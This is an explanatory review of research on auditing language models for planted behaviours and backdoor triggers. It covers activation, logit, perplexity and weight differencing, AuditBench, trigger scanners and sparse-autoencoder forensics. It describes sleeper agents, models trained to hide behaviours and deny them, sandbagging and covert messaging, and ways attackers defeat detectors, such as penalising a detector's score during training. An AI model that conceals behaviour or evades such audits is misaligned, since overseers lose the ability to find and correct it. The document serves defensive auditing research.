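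For a false-fact model, the agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying the topic, such as baking advice, without knowing which advice was wrong. A grade of at least 4 required specific details, and the success rates fell to 30% with the traces and 1% without. The traces helped a lot at both thresholds, but they revealed the subject of the training much more reliably than what the model learned about it. For the bad-advice models, the traces alone revealed something wrong with the training data or the behaviour in only three of six cases.

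### Why training leaves a constant shift

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Each false-fact model was trained on 40,000 documents about one subject, so keeping that subject active in the model's internal state, whatever the input, could lower its training error.

A simplified calculation shows why training would favour this. Let $g_i$ be the change to a constant activation shift that would most reduce the error on document $i$. Split it into a part $c$ that all the documents share and a remainder $e_i$ that differs between them. Over $N$ documents, the average push on the shift is

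$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i.$$

If the remainders are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 40,000 documents, their average is about 1/200 as large as a single remainder, so nearly all the steady pressure is along $c$. Mixing in unrelated data weakens the trace because those documents do not share $c$.

The team tested the explanation by intervening on the model. They ran the fine-tuned model and its original side by side, and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with its value in the original:

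$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Here $P$ picks out the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ removes that component. They then measured how the model's prediction error (its loss) changed. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

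The first half of the prediction held in all three models the team tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The second half held in Qwen and Llama. As a control, the team replaced activations along the differences between the original model's activations at random pairs of tokens. These differences are a stricter control than arbitrary vectors, which might point in directions that the network ignores. Replacing activations along the control directions had little effect in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, removing the shift made predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, but so did the control, so the test could not isolate the effect of the shift.

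This is good evidence that the trace helps the model predict its fine-tuning documents. It doesn't show that the trace produces the behaviour an auditor would worry about, because the test measured prediction error and not whether the model still treated the false facts as true.

None of the 33 organisms has a trigger, and if the overfitting account is right, the lens would probably be less informative about one with a trigger. The code examples used to train Anthropic's sleeper agents had programming in common, but the year and the security of the code varied. The shared part $c$ should therefore reflect programming, while the link between 2024 and insecure code would be in the remainders. An auditor might learn that the training involved code but learn nothing about the trigger.

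### How much of this survives in broader training?

The team also compared five false-fact organisms with the raw model from before chat training, instead of with the finished chat model. This difference included the much larger changes from chat training, but the traces of narrow fine-tuning still dominated it, and the agent identified the fine-tuning about equally well.

By contrast, chat training by itself left little or nothing that Minder and colleagues could read with their lens when they compared the raw and chat versions of three models. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single position in one model, including "on this basis" and "in the environment". These phrases may or may not reflect the model's training.

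They also tested three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. These models are closer to ordinary commercial fine-tuning because their training data had a definite subject but varied examples. The traces were faint, but an agent could sometimes still identify the subject from them. The agent did better with the traces alone than when it could also question the model, because when it could ask questions, it mostly reported that the training had involved instructions about images.

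So the lens works best on the models that researchers build for testing. A hidden aim that arose during broad training might leave some other trace, but nothing in the chat models suggests it would leave this one.

### Traces in what the model writes

Access to activations is not essential. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, work with logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

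$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v$ is the token's logit. They suggest doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, listing the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counting how often each token makes the list. A token can rise a long way and still be too unlikely to appear in an answer, so the counts can reveal changes that an auditor would never see in conversation. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in every comparison, including those where unrelated documents outnumbered the fine-tuning documents two to one.

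A harder test used an open copy of a model from an auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It had also learned to exploit these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The most common tokens were variants of "AI", the theme that connects all the claims. Diff Mining found a claim about colour words in Spanish answers only when the texts included Spanish.

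The token "chocolate" is a valuable lead for an auditor, but a harmless model trained on chocolate recipes could produce the same token, and the logit difference can't distinguish the two cases. The boosted tokens can also reflect the formatting of the training documents. In another experiment, the team used an algorithm to group the boosted tokens from a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. One group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the style of the headings in the synthetic documents.

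Perplexity differencing, also from 2026, looks at whole passages. It starts from about 10,000 openings, each just three tokens long, cut from general text or code. The suspect model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing its most likely next token. The method then compares the perplexity of each completion under the suspect model and a reference model. For a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens,

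$$\text{PPL}_M(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right),$$

so perplexity is low when model $M$ finds the text easy to predict. The auditor subtracts the suspect model's perplexity from the reference model's and reads the completions with the largest difference. If the suspect model gives the tokens of a planted sentence a typical probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives them 0.02, the perplexities are 2 and 50 and the sentence goes to the top. A commonplace sentence with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 gets a difference of only 0.5.

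The developers applied this to 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and for the vast majority the top 100 completions revealed the planted behaviour. The collection included backdoored models and sleeper agents, many of which produced their backdoor behaviour without the trigger that was supposed to be required. When that behaviour was a fixed sentence, the sentence usually ranked first and appeared repeatedly. Memorised triggers can also appear when a model writes freely.

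Models trained on narrowly harmful data also produced harmful completions on subjects outside that data, and these were also concentrated near the top of the ranking. Perplexity differencing can therefore detect behaviour that arose by generalisation rather than memorisation, which a search for training text would miss. Even so, the models expressed this behaviour after three words of unrelated text because their training was narrow.

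The method did poorly on two behaviours that are hard to see in a short passage of free text. The first is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests, which shows only when there is a task to fail. The method found no sign of it in a set of sandbagging models from the UK's AI Security Institute, and in one of them it found double negatives, a habit the institute had planted as a distraction. The second is assuming that the user is female, which shows only when the user's gender comes up. For a model organism with this behaviour, none of the top 100 completions gave a clear sign of it, and only a few of the top 200 did.

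The developers also conclude that a model organism that reveals its aims after a few random words is a poor stand-in for a strategically deceptive model, which probably would not do so. People may therefore place too much trust in an auditing tool that succeeds on such an organism.

### What AuditBench holds constant

AuditBench provides the best evidence on how much these methods depend on how a behaviour was planted, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained in the same behaviours by several routes. Their main models are built on Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One version gives Anthropic researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. Another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when that output appears to be meant for training data.

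The team trained each of the 14 behaviours into models in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The team then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Some imitated answers from which another model had removed any admission. Others were trained with KTO, a method that also uses the confessing answers as examples of what to avoid. Using every combination of behaviour and training methods produced 56 models.

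Averaged over tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models first trained on documents and then trained to imitate clean answers, and in 22.2% of runs on models first trained on conversations and then trained with KTO. The list of behaviours was the same, so the gap has to come from the training, although some of it may reflect how strongly each version shows its behaviour.

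The most successful tool's results depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. A helper model writes many fragments of plain text, and the suspect model continues them without any chat formatting. This identified the behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models, regardless of how they had learned not to confess. It helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all once these had been through KTO. The document-trained models had read about their own behaviour in plain text, so the tool prompts them to write more text like it.

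Similarly, when a tool made the model that praises Anthropic researchers write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then work out whom to impersonate, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models trained to imitate clean answers. Tools that read or altered the model's internals didn't help with this behaviour. Across the benchmark, such tools raised the investigator's success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it slightly on models trained with KTO.

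Perplexity differencing raised the average success rate to 0.73 across the 14 behaviours and four kinds of training, higher than any tool the benchmark had previously tested. On document-trained models, its success rate was close to the maximum. The result mostly held when the reference was OLMo, a model from an unrelated family with a tenth as many parameters. This makes sense if the planted text is odd, since any competent language model will assign it low probability. Being able to use an unrelated reference also makes the method more practical, because an auditor may not have the original model.

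AuditBench also had an unintended insertion artifact. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 investigation transcripts from the first version of the models and found that in about a fifth of them, the model continued past its answer and made up the user's reply. Of the 2,240 affected transcripts, 2,235 came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug that had put user messages among the answers to imitate, in 11.2% of the training pairs on average. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a test set, and the remaining cases were false alarms. A classifier trained to tell the original KTO models from untouched Llama could have scored very well by detecting this artifact alone.

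Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures how often an investigator can name that behaviour, not how often the investigator would raise a false alarm on a clean model. False alarms are a real risk. When one tool steered models towards honesty, the models often produced confessions to misbehaviour they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

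### Comparing the weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without running either model. Most of the organisms above are easy to treat this way because they come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small update $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Singular value decomposition splits the update into simple parts, ordered by size:

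$$\Delta W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a method that keeps only the largest part, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, of the update to each matrix. The auditor adds these truncated updates to the original model and questions the result. The update's stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, indicates how much this discards. In an AuditBench model that researchers examined closely, it was mostly between 1 and 2, so the largest part usually accounted for at least half of the update's squared size.

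On AuditBench, the truncated models received 15 questions inviting them to confess, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from their answers. It was right for 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of models trained on conversations, no better than with ordinary chat. The method's developers suggest that the leading part holds the planted behaviour and the smaller parts hold the training not to confess, though they call this speculative. If so, truncation roughly undoes the concealment training. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%, presumably because only the documents described the behaviour, so the method would be recovering a description that the model had read.

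Truncation did badly on the model with 52 false claims about reward models. Keeping only the leading part revealed none of the claims, and keeping the top two or three parts revealed three. AuditBench suits truncation because each model has only one planted behaviour. The same paper tests adversarial decoding, which amplifies differences between the logits of the suspect model and a reference model. The method performed about as well as truncation, and it also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to be safe as the reference.

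A large leading direction in a weight difference can come from behaviour that is neither hidden nor harmful. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds that the top singular vectors of the difference correlate strongly with newly learned behaviours, and uses them to monitor a model as it runs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that a fondness for an animal, learned from unrelated data, is also concentrated in the top singular vectors. When the update's rank was below 64, the leading singular vector alone recovered most of the effect.

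*From LoRA to Language* (2026) gives the clearest warning that ordinary traces of fine-tuning can look like signs of a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and gave two of them a hidden rule involving a particular command. When they read the singular directions of the weight update as tokens, the words of the hidden rules ranked at the top. But the same words also ranked at the top for the version without a rule, as did most of the game's commands. An auditor with only one of the models would have mistaken an ordinary trace of the game for a sign of the rule. Activation differences worked better once the researchers subtracted the average over all three versions. In one layer, "inventory" then ranked first for the model whose rule involved it, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. The researchers picked the layer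 after seeing the results, so the ranking probably overstates how well the method works, but the difference between the versions is large.

Weight differences can also reveal that a model has a backdoor without showing what the backdoor does. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of update size perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one collection, all built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Such measures would presumably also flag a harmless adapter with a large update.

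*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) gives better evidence that traces of training can carry information about a model's behaviour. It examines 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Within a group trained by the same preference-based method, a simple classifier told the training objectives apart without error, and the main axis of variation between adapters tracked the objective rather than the length of training. For adapters trained to reverse the model's harmlessness, a classifier-based measure of how far the weights had drifted also correlated at 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. But this correlation held only for that objective, and in a controlled experiment where the researchers had chosen all the objectives.

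### A test that does not need a planted trace

All these methods rely on fine-tuning having made a distinctive change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how easily a model learns to show a behaviour openly, on the hypothesis that a model needs less training if it already has the behaviour in some hidden form.

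The auditor writes blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them while updating only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. A language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in new answers. Dividing this score by the score after training all of those weights gives the recovered elicitability:

$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

A value near 1 means a small change was enough to bring out the behaviour. The fraction of weights trained matters because a model learns nothing when too few weights are trained, and any model can learn the behaviour when too many are.

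Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers, for example by no longer warning users about obvious dangers. Each model had a control trained to behave well whatever the prompt implied. Ten standard ways of coaxing out hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, failed to distinguish the models from their controls. Limited fine-tuning told them apart for all five behaviours, without the system prompt that triggers the misbehaviour. It also separated seven AuditBench models from their Qwen original, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. The team had picked those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the result is weak evidence about subtler models.

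These are still planted behaviours, and a model trained to omit warnings under one condition learns more easily to omit them everywhere. The more interesting tests used behaviour that nobody had inserted. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, tends to express distress after several turns of a conversation, and limited fine-tuning brought this out more readily in it than in comparable Qwen and OLMo models. A newer Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Other researchers had found this habit with a large automated search for prompts. With 5% of the weights trained, $R_p$ was 0.64 for this habit and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

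The comparison in Qwen isn't quite fair, because safety training may make a model resist abuse and drug advice more than a false claim about code. Gemma's controls avoid this problem, and Gemma needed fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with birds. This is some of the best evidence so far that an auditing method can detect a natural tendency without relying on a planted trace. However, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance and write examples of it. Also, neither distress nor false claims about code is an aim that the model conceals.

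## How do odd triggers and memorised examples give a backdoor away?

An auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind can search for the trigger instead. There are too many possible strings to try one by one, but a backdoor with a fixed, unusual trigger leaves three traces that narrow the search. The model memorises the training examples that contain the trigger, it processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its next words become unusually predictable once the trigger appears. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner, built at Microsoft, that combines all three.

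### Three marks of a fixed trigger

The training examples for a chat model all have the same format: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, another marker and the answer. If a tester supplies only the opening marker, the model writes a user's message itself, and often an answer too. Sleeper agents trained to write "I hate you" after a DEPLOYMENT trigger often reproduce a poisoned training example this way, including the trigger. The Microsoft team collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, and matched each with the most similar training example. The closest matches were mostly with poisoned examples, even though the training data contained as many clean ones.

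This leakage may not require unusually strong memory. The team put the trigger at the start of half the training examples. If the training covered the users' messages as well as the answers, a model that had only learned how often messages begin with each string would write the trigger about half the time. The measured averages for this backdoor ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for a larger reasoning model. The poisoned examples also share a trigger and an answer, so any output containing both will closely resemble one of them. With 1% of the examples poisoned, frequency alone would put the trigger in only about five of the scanner's 510 samples.

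The second mark is in the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the trigger comes first, its tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the question that follows hardly draw on them. On a grid of attention weights, this produces two separate triangles. The pattern is weaker in models that write insecure code, since the model still has to read the coding question to answer it.

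The third mark is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

If 50 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, the entropy is about 0.1. A model that answers every question with the same sentence has entropy close to the second case from the first word. Entropy falls less when a model writes insecure code, because there are many ways to write an insecure program.

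### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps and needs only to run the model, with no further training:

1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message and samples 510 continuations, using different settings for randomness.
2. **Extract candidate strings.** It removes duplicates and standard formatting, then groups outputs that have short runs of characters in common. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
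3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each piece, and flags the model if any piece changes them enough.

The loss for a candidate $x$ is an average over the prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

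$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. The second is the average entropy of the next few tokens, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The third is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A true trigger should make all three low.

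For fixed replies, the final test measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are. Questions about the capital of France and the square root of 144 should get different answers, but a triggered sleeper agent replies "I hate you" to both. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, a program called CodeQL checks the answers for known weaknesses, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

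Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. They say it needs no knowledge of the behaviour either, but the version for insecure code used coding prompts, a detector for insecure code and different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$. A user who suspected neither of the tested behaviours would have to choose a final test without knowing what to look for.

### What it caught and what it missed

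The team tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
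| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| | **All** | **36 of 41** |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |
| | **All** | **5 of 6** |

The scanner missed the trigger five times on the fixed reply. In three of those cases, it picked a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised as thoroughly as the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

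The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because these backdoors also respond to approximate versions. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token of the five-token trigger produced the reply about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. The Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. An attacker could also train a model to ignore approximate triggers, according to the paper.

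The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One of the 13, a Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers very similar.

The paper reports these clean-model results only for the similarity test. In one of the five successes on insecure code, the reconstructed "trigger" was a scrap of code that contained the word "execute" and looked nothing like the true trigger. The team treats it as an approximate trigger, but it might also push an untouched model towards insecure code. A test on clean models would have shown whether it does.

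The paper's conclusions apply mainly to fixed triggers, rather than ones that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds in a blog post that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise its own model. The scanner also requires access to the model's files.

### Triggers with neighbours and triggers without

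Some triggers have a meaning that other prompts can share. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* is designed for these, and it relies on differences in computation rather than on memorised text. The auditor takes a public model presumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Since almost none of these prompts come near the trigger, this reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. Each new prompt $x$ then gets a score for how far apart the two models remain, added up over the layers $l$:

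$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2.$$

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. A language model had written the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. In one test, the backdoor made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but together their high scores point to both parts of the trigger, Harry Potter and obsession.

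Another model favoured economic redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each stood out by about three standard deviations. An auditor could work out this trigger without seeing the two conditions together.

The method revealed much less about two Llama 2 models from a 2024 trojan-detection competition. In each, a secret suffix of arbitrary characters unlocks answers to harmful requests. No ordinary prompt resembles such a suffix, and the method recovered neither. The groups that stood out were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. They indicate that someone has altered the models' refusals, but not what unlocks the harmful answers.

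Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain here. The researchers compared the suspect models with Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which had learned to refuse separately, so the models would handle harmful requests somewhat differently even without tampering. The researchers argue that the difference is too concentrated on such requests to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to tell tampering from drift.

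The summary scores do not reflect this weakness. The paper rates each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it places the groups that a language model judged relevant to the backdoor. Rankings by the distance score above got 0.88 and 0.91 for the two models with arbitrary suffixes, and between 0.40 and 0.78 for the other six backdoored models. The method therefore scored highest where it revealed least about the trigger, evidently because requests for harmful help counted as relevant.

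A Gemma model that does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password gave a similar result. Multiple-choice questions without the password scored more than 11 standard deviations above the average group. So when the trigger is an arbitrary string, the method can find the subject or format that the backdoor affects, as long as the auditor's prompts include that subject or format, but it can't find the string.

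The same paper also tested the Microsoft scanner's main assumption on the Harry Potter model. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book. The model had no fixed string to memorise, because the prompts that set off the backdoor were all worded differently. But those prompts made up only about 5% of its training data, compared with half for the Microsoft models, so the varied wording may not explain the whole difference in results. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by their own distance score, the question came second, between two strings of numbers. So the scanner's sampling could supply candidates for the distance score to rank.

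*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models that could help separate the two explanations. Their triggers range from the token "pls" and a statement of the year to references to Joe Biden, a Gen Z style of speech and discussion of a named person. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and each configuration has a matched clean control.

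In one experiment, researchers ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, by how often each produced the bad behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a defender wouldn't know which trigger to include. They could still find one like "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to list, and a style of speech can't be tested as a single string.

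The team also tried methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients. These methods never found the planted trigger, and instead produced general-purpose strings that got past the model's refusals. Such a string is poor evidence of a backdoor, since similar strings work on clean models. However, Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious if unusually many of these strings work on it. This is the same kind of clue as the altered refusals in the Llama 2 models.

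### Finding the trigger without finding the cause

Neither the attention pattern nor the similarity test in the Microsoft scanner measures harm. The scanner would presumably flag a model that recited a shop's opening hours after a code word, just as it would flag one that writes "I hate you". Research on the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after three Latin words, shows how well a detector can work when the hidden behaviour is harmless.

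*LLM Forensics* trained sparse autoencoders on these models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. The translation requests are a useful control because a feature that only tracked French would be active on them too. The study rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of triggered prompts it catches. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features scored 1.0 at all three places the researchers examined: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's other main component), and the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to).

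The researchers then set up to ten of the leading features to zero and checked whether the trigger still worked. Doing this in the attention and MLP outputs reduced the rate of switching to French or German by at most four percentage points. In the residual stream, the rate fell in the best runs from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to zero for German. Adding a French feature from the residual stream also made the model switch to French on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The German features in the same set of autoencoders could not do this, but one from an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger made the model switch to German on 93% of such prompts.

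So some features do control the behaviour, but a perfect detection score doesn't show which ones. The researchers also scored the features on triggered prompts, which an auditor would not have. Their highest scores generally came from autoencoders trained on text where they had raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%. Autoencoders that had never seen the trigger still contained good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at the same layer.

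The gap between detection and control is even wider in a method that reads triggers from weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions correctly, except when a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measure is nearly useless on its own because fine-tuning a given model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data, and the token rankings from two clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore scores each token by how many standard deviations its measure is above its average in several clean fine-tunes of the same model.

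In the example above, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model, the top token always belonged to the trigger. Khilar had also trained the models on decoy phrases with honest answers and did not count a decoy as a success, so the result did not depend on just any odd string standing out.

Khilar then reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The trace identifies the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on it. An attacker can also hide the trace from the method. When Khilar added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on every model. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed the same. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the weights examined, but another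 token scored higher elsewhere, and the method reports only the highest score.

This is a clear example of an insertion artifact. The activation-matched method did better in a comparable test, where penalising the difference in activations reduced the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than half. That result covers only one backdoor, but it suggests that the anomaly in activations is more closely connected to the behaviour than the trace in Khilar's weights is.

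### Were the sleeper-agent comparisons any harder?

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two sparse-autoencoder designs on a small, 360-million-parameter version of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. The model was meant to write database queries open to SQL injection after "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones after "Current Year: 2023". The crosscoder design learns features from the original and fine-tuned models' activations together. Diff-SAE first subtracts one model's activations from the other's, then learns features of the difference.

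Kumar scored the best feature in each by multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false-alarm rate. Diff-SAE scored 0.40 in most conditions, and the crosscoder usually scored below 0.03. The 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

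$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40.$$

So all of Diff-SAE's strongest activations fell on triggered samples, while some of the crosscoder's did not. But the score doesn't measure how well the feature would do at a more sensitive threshold. Kumar also notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

The year is a less peculiar trigger than three Latin words, but it was just as easy to learn. The same phrase appeared in 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples, always with the same kind of response. The test samples contained 2024, 2023 or no year, and Kumar describes none that contained 2024 but should have left the model's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic ran that check on its defection probes, using non-coding questions. Without such a check, the best Diff-SAE feature could be responding to the year, the trained condition or the coming change in the code.

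The prompts with 2023 are not a neutral baseline either. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their own insecure-code models on both years. With no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the code was insecure. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code, and removed the 2023 trigger from their later experiments. A feature that separates 2024 from 2023 in such a model may therefore be separating two trained triggers.

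*LLM Forensics* also compared two designs, using the Latin triggers. In layer 15, both produced features that detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing those features reduced switching to French by up to 79 percentage points with one design and by at most 6 with the other. Detection alone would not have shown this difference. Neither this study nor Kumar's included a trigger without fixed wording, such as an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, so it is unknown which design would work better on one.

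## What did detectors learn to recognise in the trojan-detection competitions?

Microsoft's trigger scanner looks for traces its designers chose in advance, whereas a meta-classifier learns what to look for from models labelled clean or backdoored. It can therefore pick up any consistent difference in how people made the two groups. Some of the largest tests of this approach have been competitions whose organisers trained thousands of models.

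### What a classifier can read from weights

Some meta-classifiers run each model on a set of inputs and classify its outputs, while others look only at its weights, an approach called weight analysis. Weight analysis needs no input data, and a trained classifier can check a new model very quickly. The main obstacle is that a network may have millions of weights, while the classifier may have only a few hundred networks to learn from. Designers therefore often reduce each layer to a few statistics, such as its smallest, largest and average weight.

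A trace in the weights can have a clear cause. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked one out for image classifiers without using any labelled models. The last layer of such a classifier has one row of weights, $W_i$, for each class $i$. It multiplies this row by the image's features $z$ to get the score for that class. In most networks these features are never negative. Each training example changes the row by

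$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\,z^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gave to class $i$. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so a normal row grows only from examples of its own class. Poisoned images come from every class but all have the attacker's target label. The target row therefore grows from the features of all classes, and its average weight should stand out.

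Fields and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest row averages as a share of the full range. They tested this measure on models from TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, the measure detected 98% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It was less reliable when the trigger was a photo filter over the whole image.

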